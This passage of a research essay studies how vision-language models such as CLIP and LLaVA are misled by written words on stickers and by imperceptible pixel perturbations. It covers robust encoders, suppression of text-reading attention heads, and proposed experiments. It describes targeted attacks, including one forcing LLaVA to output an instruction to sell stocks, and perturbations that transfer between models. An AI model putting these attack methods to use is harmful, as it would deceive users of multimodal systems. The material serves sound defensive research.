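With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA lost 26% of its original accuracy on questions about text but only 8% on general questions. With the corresponding TeCoA encoder, it lost 44% and 15%. The resistant input layer suppresses the fine detail needed to read small text, but a large word on a sticker can remain legible. Part of the loss may also occur because LLaVA's language model learned to use the original encoder.

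The separation is therefore incomplete. One could measure it properly by taking pictures that each model classifies correctly with a blank sticker, adding a misleading word in several letter sizes, and counting how often the model chooses the written class. If FARE resists small words but not large ones, its training has changed how much detail CLIP can read more than how strongly CLIP relies on the words it reads.

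### Attacking a model without its reading heads

The opposite case is a model whose reading heads have been suppressed with Hufe and colleagues' method or a related one. The main experiments in the studies behind these methods don't include pixel attacks, so the following test is a proposal.

Liu and colleagues measured how suppressing different numbers of attention heads in ViT-H/14 changes the influence of written words. Without suppression, the model classified 42.0% of RTA-100 pictures by the written word. Suppressing 4, 15 and 24 heads lowered this to 27.1%, 15.4% and 14.0%, respectively, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures stayed between 83.2% and 83.9%. If pixel attacks depend on the same heads, they should become harder when 15 heads are suppressed instead of 4, but only slightly harder when 24 are suppressed instead of 15.

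The experimenter would prepare an unaltered encoder, one with its reading heads suppressed, and several with the same number of randomly chosen late heads suppressed. They would then compute a targeted attack on each encoder from that encoder's own gradient. The main measurement is the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds on pictures with a blank sticker, where no word competes with the target.

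| Smallest budget after suppressing the reading heads | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| About the same | Pixel attacks can do without these heads |
| Much higher, and higher than after suppressing random heads | Pixel attacks depend on these heads, which makes redirection more plausible |
| Higher by the same amount as after suppressing random heads | Losing any late heads makes the attack harder |
| Lower | The heads helped the depicted class, or suppressing them damaged object recognition |

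The budget seems most likely to stay the same. CLIP still recognises objects well without these heads, so an attacker can still exploit the parts of the model that do so. Together with the audit, that result would be evidence that pixel changes and written words act through at least partly separate mechanisms.

Pictures with a misleading word need a separate analysis, because suppressing the reading heads changes which class the target has to overtake. In the earlier example, the margin's absolute gradients add up to 5,000, or nearly 20 points per grey level. If "truck" leads the target, "dog", by 7 on a picture of a ship with a TRUCK sticker, the attack needs about 0.36 grey levels. Suppose that suppressing the heads puts "ship" first, 4 ahead of "dog", and lowers the gradient total to 4,500. The attack then needs only 0.23 grey levels, so the model seems more vulnerable although it has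 become less sensitive to pixel changes. With a blank sticker, "ship" leads by 4 both before and after suppression, so the required budget rises from 0.20 to 0.23, which correctly reflects the lower sensitivity.

The experimenter should also take the perturbations made against the unaltered encoder and test them on the encoder with its reading heads suppressed. If they still produce the target, the original attack didn't depend on those heads. If they fail while fresh attacks at the same budget succeed, the original perturbations may have used the heads even though another route was available. The experimenter should again suppress random heads as a control.

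*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* includes a conditional version that suppresses a head only when its output exceeds a threshold. This version is unsuitable for this test because the gradient doesn't reflect suppression turning on or off. An attack might fail because it lacks that information, or succeed by keeping the head's output just below the threshold. Suppressing the same heads on every picture avoids both problems.

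Suppression also leaves some reading intact. In ViT-g/14, Liu and colleagues reduced the share of RTA-100 pictures classified by the written word from 45.8% to 23.4%. Models trained on pictures with little visible text would be a useful comparison. *Less is More* (2023) trains CLIP models on data with the text filtered out or blurred. It tests them by adding to each picture the name of the class that CLIP most often confuses with the correct one. This is a demanding typographic test, but a pixel test should also include unrelated words, because it is easier to perturb a picture toward a target that already resembles the depicted class.

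### Models that generate text

Results at CLIP's class token may not apply to models such as LLaVA, whose language models receive vectors from many patch positions, with or without the class token. Stopping the class token from collecting a word may therefore leave the word in the sticker's patch vectors, where the language model can still use it.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues used a stronger intervention in three families of text-generating models. In each image encoder, they looked for heads that respond to text and set those heads' outputs to zero at every position. Many of these encoders have no class token, so they scored the heads by their contribution to the first patch, in the top-left corner, which may collect information about the whole picture. They tested the models on RIO-Bench questions about objects in pictures with misleading text. The table shows average accuracy in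 percent for the largest and smallest gains and one in between.

| Model | Original | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 44.35 | 46.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11 | 71.69 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07 | 53.08 |

Across seven models, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 1.73 points, compared with 12 to 23 points for CLIP on RTA-100. The two benchmarks measure different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the small gains suggest that text reaches the answer by other routes, that the top-left patch is a poor substitute for a class token, or that misleading text has less effect on these questions. Asking the altered models to write out the text would help to decide between these explanations, since success would show that the word still reaches the output.

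The language model may matter as well. In Jia and colleagues' tests, BLIP2 versions that use FLAN-T5 to generate answers withstood misleading text somewhat better than those that use OPT. But the researchers gave one of the OPT versions example questions and answers first and tested the others without examples, which could explain some of the difference.

Pixel attacks, by contrast, strongly affect LLaVA. On TextVQA, an attack of 2/255 lowered its accuracy with the original CLIP encoder from 37.1% to 0.5%, and an attack of 4/255 lowered it to zero. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, accuracy was 15.8% under the weaker attack and 10.9% under the stronger one. Imperceptible changes can therefore make a model answer questions about written text incorrectly, whether or not it can still read the text.

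Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked LLaVA to make it output one of six chosen sentences, such as an instruction to sell stocks. They used 25 pictures per sentence and 10,000 steps per attack. Every attack succeeded at 2/255 with the original encoder, but none succeeded with the encoders trained at 4/255, even at 4/255. Since only the encoder differed, the attacks evidently exploited weaknesses in CLIP that the rest of LLaVA could not correct.

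Perturbations can transfer between text-generating models that share an encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same CLIP encoder but different language models. Perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5 on a standard measure of agreement with human captions. The same perturbations did little harm when LLaVA used a FARE or TeCoA encoder instead.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* tested its early-layer changes in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL against attacks that make a model misidentify one object. Their budget, 16/255, was much larger than in most CLIP experiments. Without a defence, LLaVA answered 22.6% of questions about the object correctly and Qwen3-VL 37.9%. With the filter and a set of fixed vectors trained on 2,000 attacked pictures, the best results were 79.4% for LLaVA and 73.8% for Qwen3-VL. So similar early changes helped two different image encoders,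 although the doubt about reused perturbations applies here too.

None of these experiments put a misleading word and a pixel attack in the same picture. LLaVA would suit that test because it can answer separate questions about the object and the word. The experimenter could start with a picture of a ship with a TRUCK sticker and alter its pixels until the class token in LLaVA's CLIP encoder matches "dog" best, then give LLaVA the altered picture and ask it to write out the word on the sticker.

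If LLaVA outputs "truck", the patch vectors still contain the word. The word may no longer reach CLIP's class token, or other evidence may outweigh it. If LLaVA outputs "dog", the perturbation may have changed the information about the letters in the patch vectors. But LLaVA might also output "dog" because the whole picture now seems to show one, so repeating the attack with a blank sticker is an essential control. Using words unrelated to the scene would also make it harder for the language model to guess the answer.

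### Differences between the models being compared

Published models often differ in more than their resistance to words or pixels. SigLIP2, another family of image–text models, did best overall in Jia and colleagues' audit, but its training data and loss differed from CLIP's, so we can't use its advantage to identify which internal parts matter. Comparing an OpenAI encoder fine-tuned with FARE to an OpenCLIP encoder without reading heads has the same problem, because the original models were trained on different collections of pictures and captions.

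Resolution affects both influences. LLaVA's encoder takes pictures 336 pixels wide, while many CLIP encoders take pictures 224 pixels wide. The larger input makes small words easier to read and gives a pixel attacker 2.25 times as many colour values to change. Model size also matters, because suppressing reading heads works much better in some encoders than in others. Lost accuracy is harder to remove from the comparison, but experimenters can limit its effect by using only pictures that every model classifies correctly with a blank sticker, and by matching the size of the depicted class's lead across models.

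A cleaner design would make all the changes to one encoder, which would keep training data, resolution and size the same. The training-free defence in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* filters the picture and modifies the first attention block using CLIP's response to a white image. Head suppression changes only selected heads. Neither method alters the weights, so an experimenter could create four versions of the same CLIP model: one unaltered, one with the early-layer defence, one with its reading heads suppressed, and one with both changes.

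The experimenter would locate the reading heads separately in the models with and without the early-layer defence, then run new pixel attacks on each of the four versions. If the two influences rely on largely separate mechanisms, the defence should raise the required pixel budget by about the same factor whether or not the reading heads are active. Suppressing those heads should also reduce the influence of written words by a similar amount with or without the defence.
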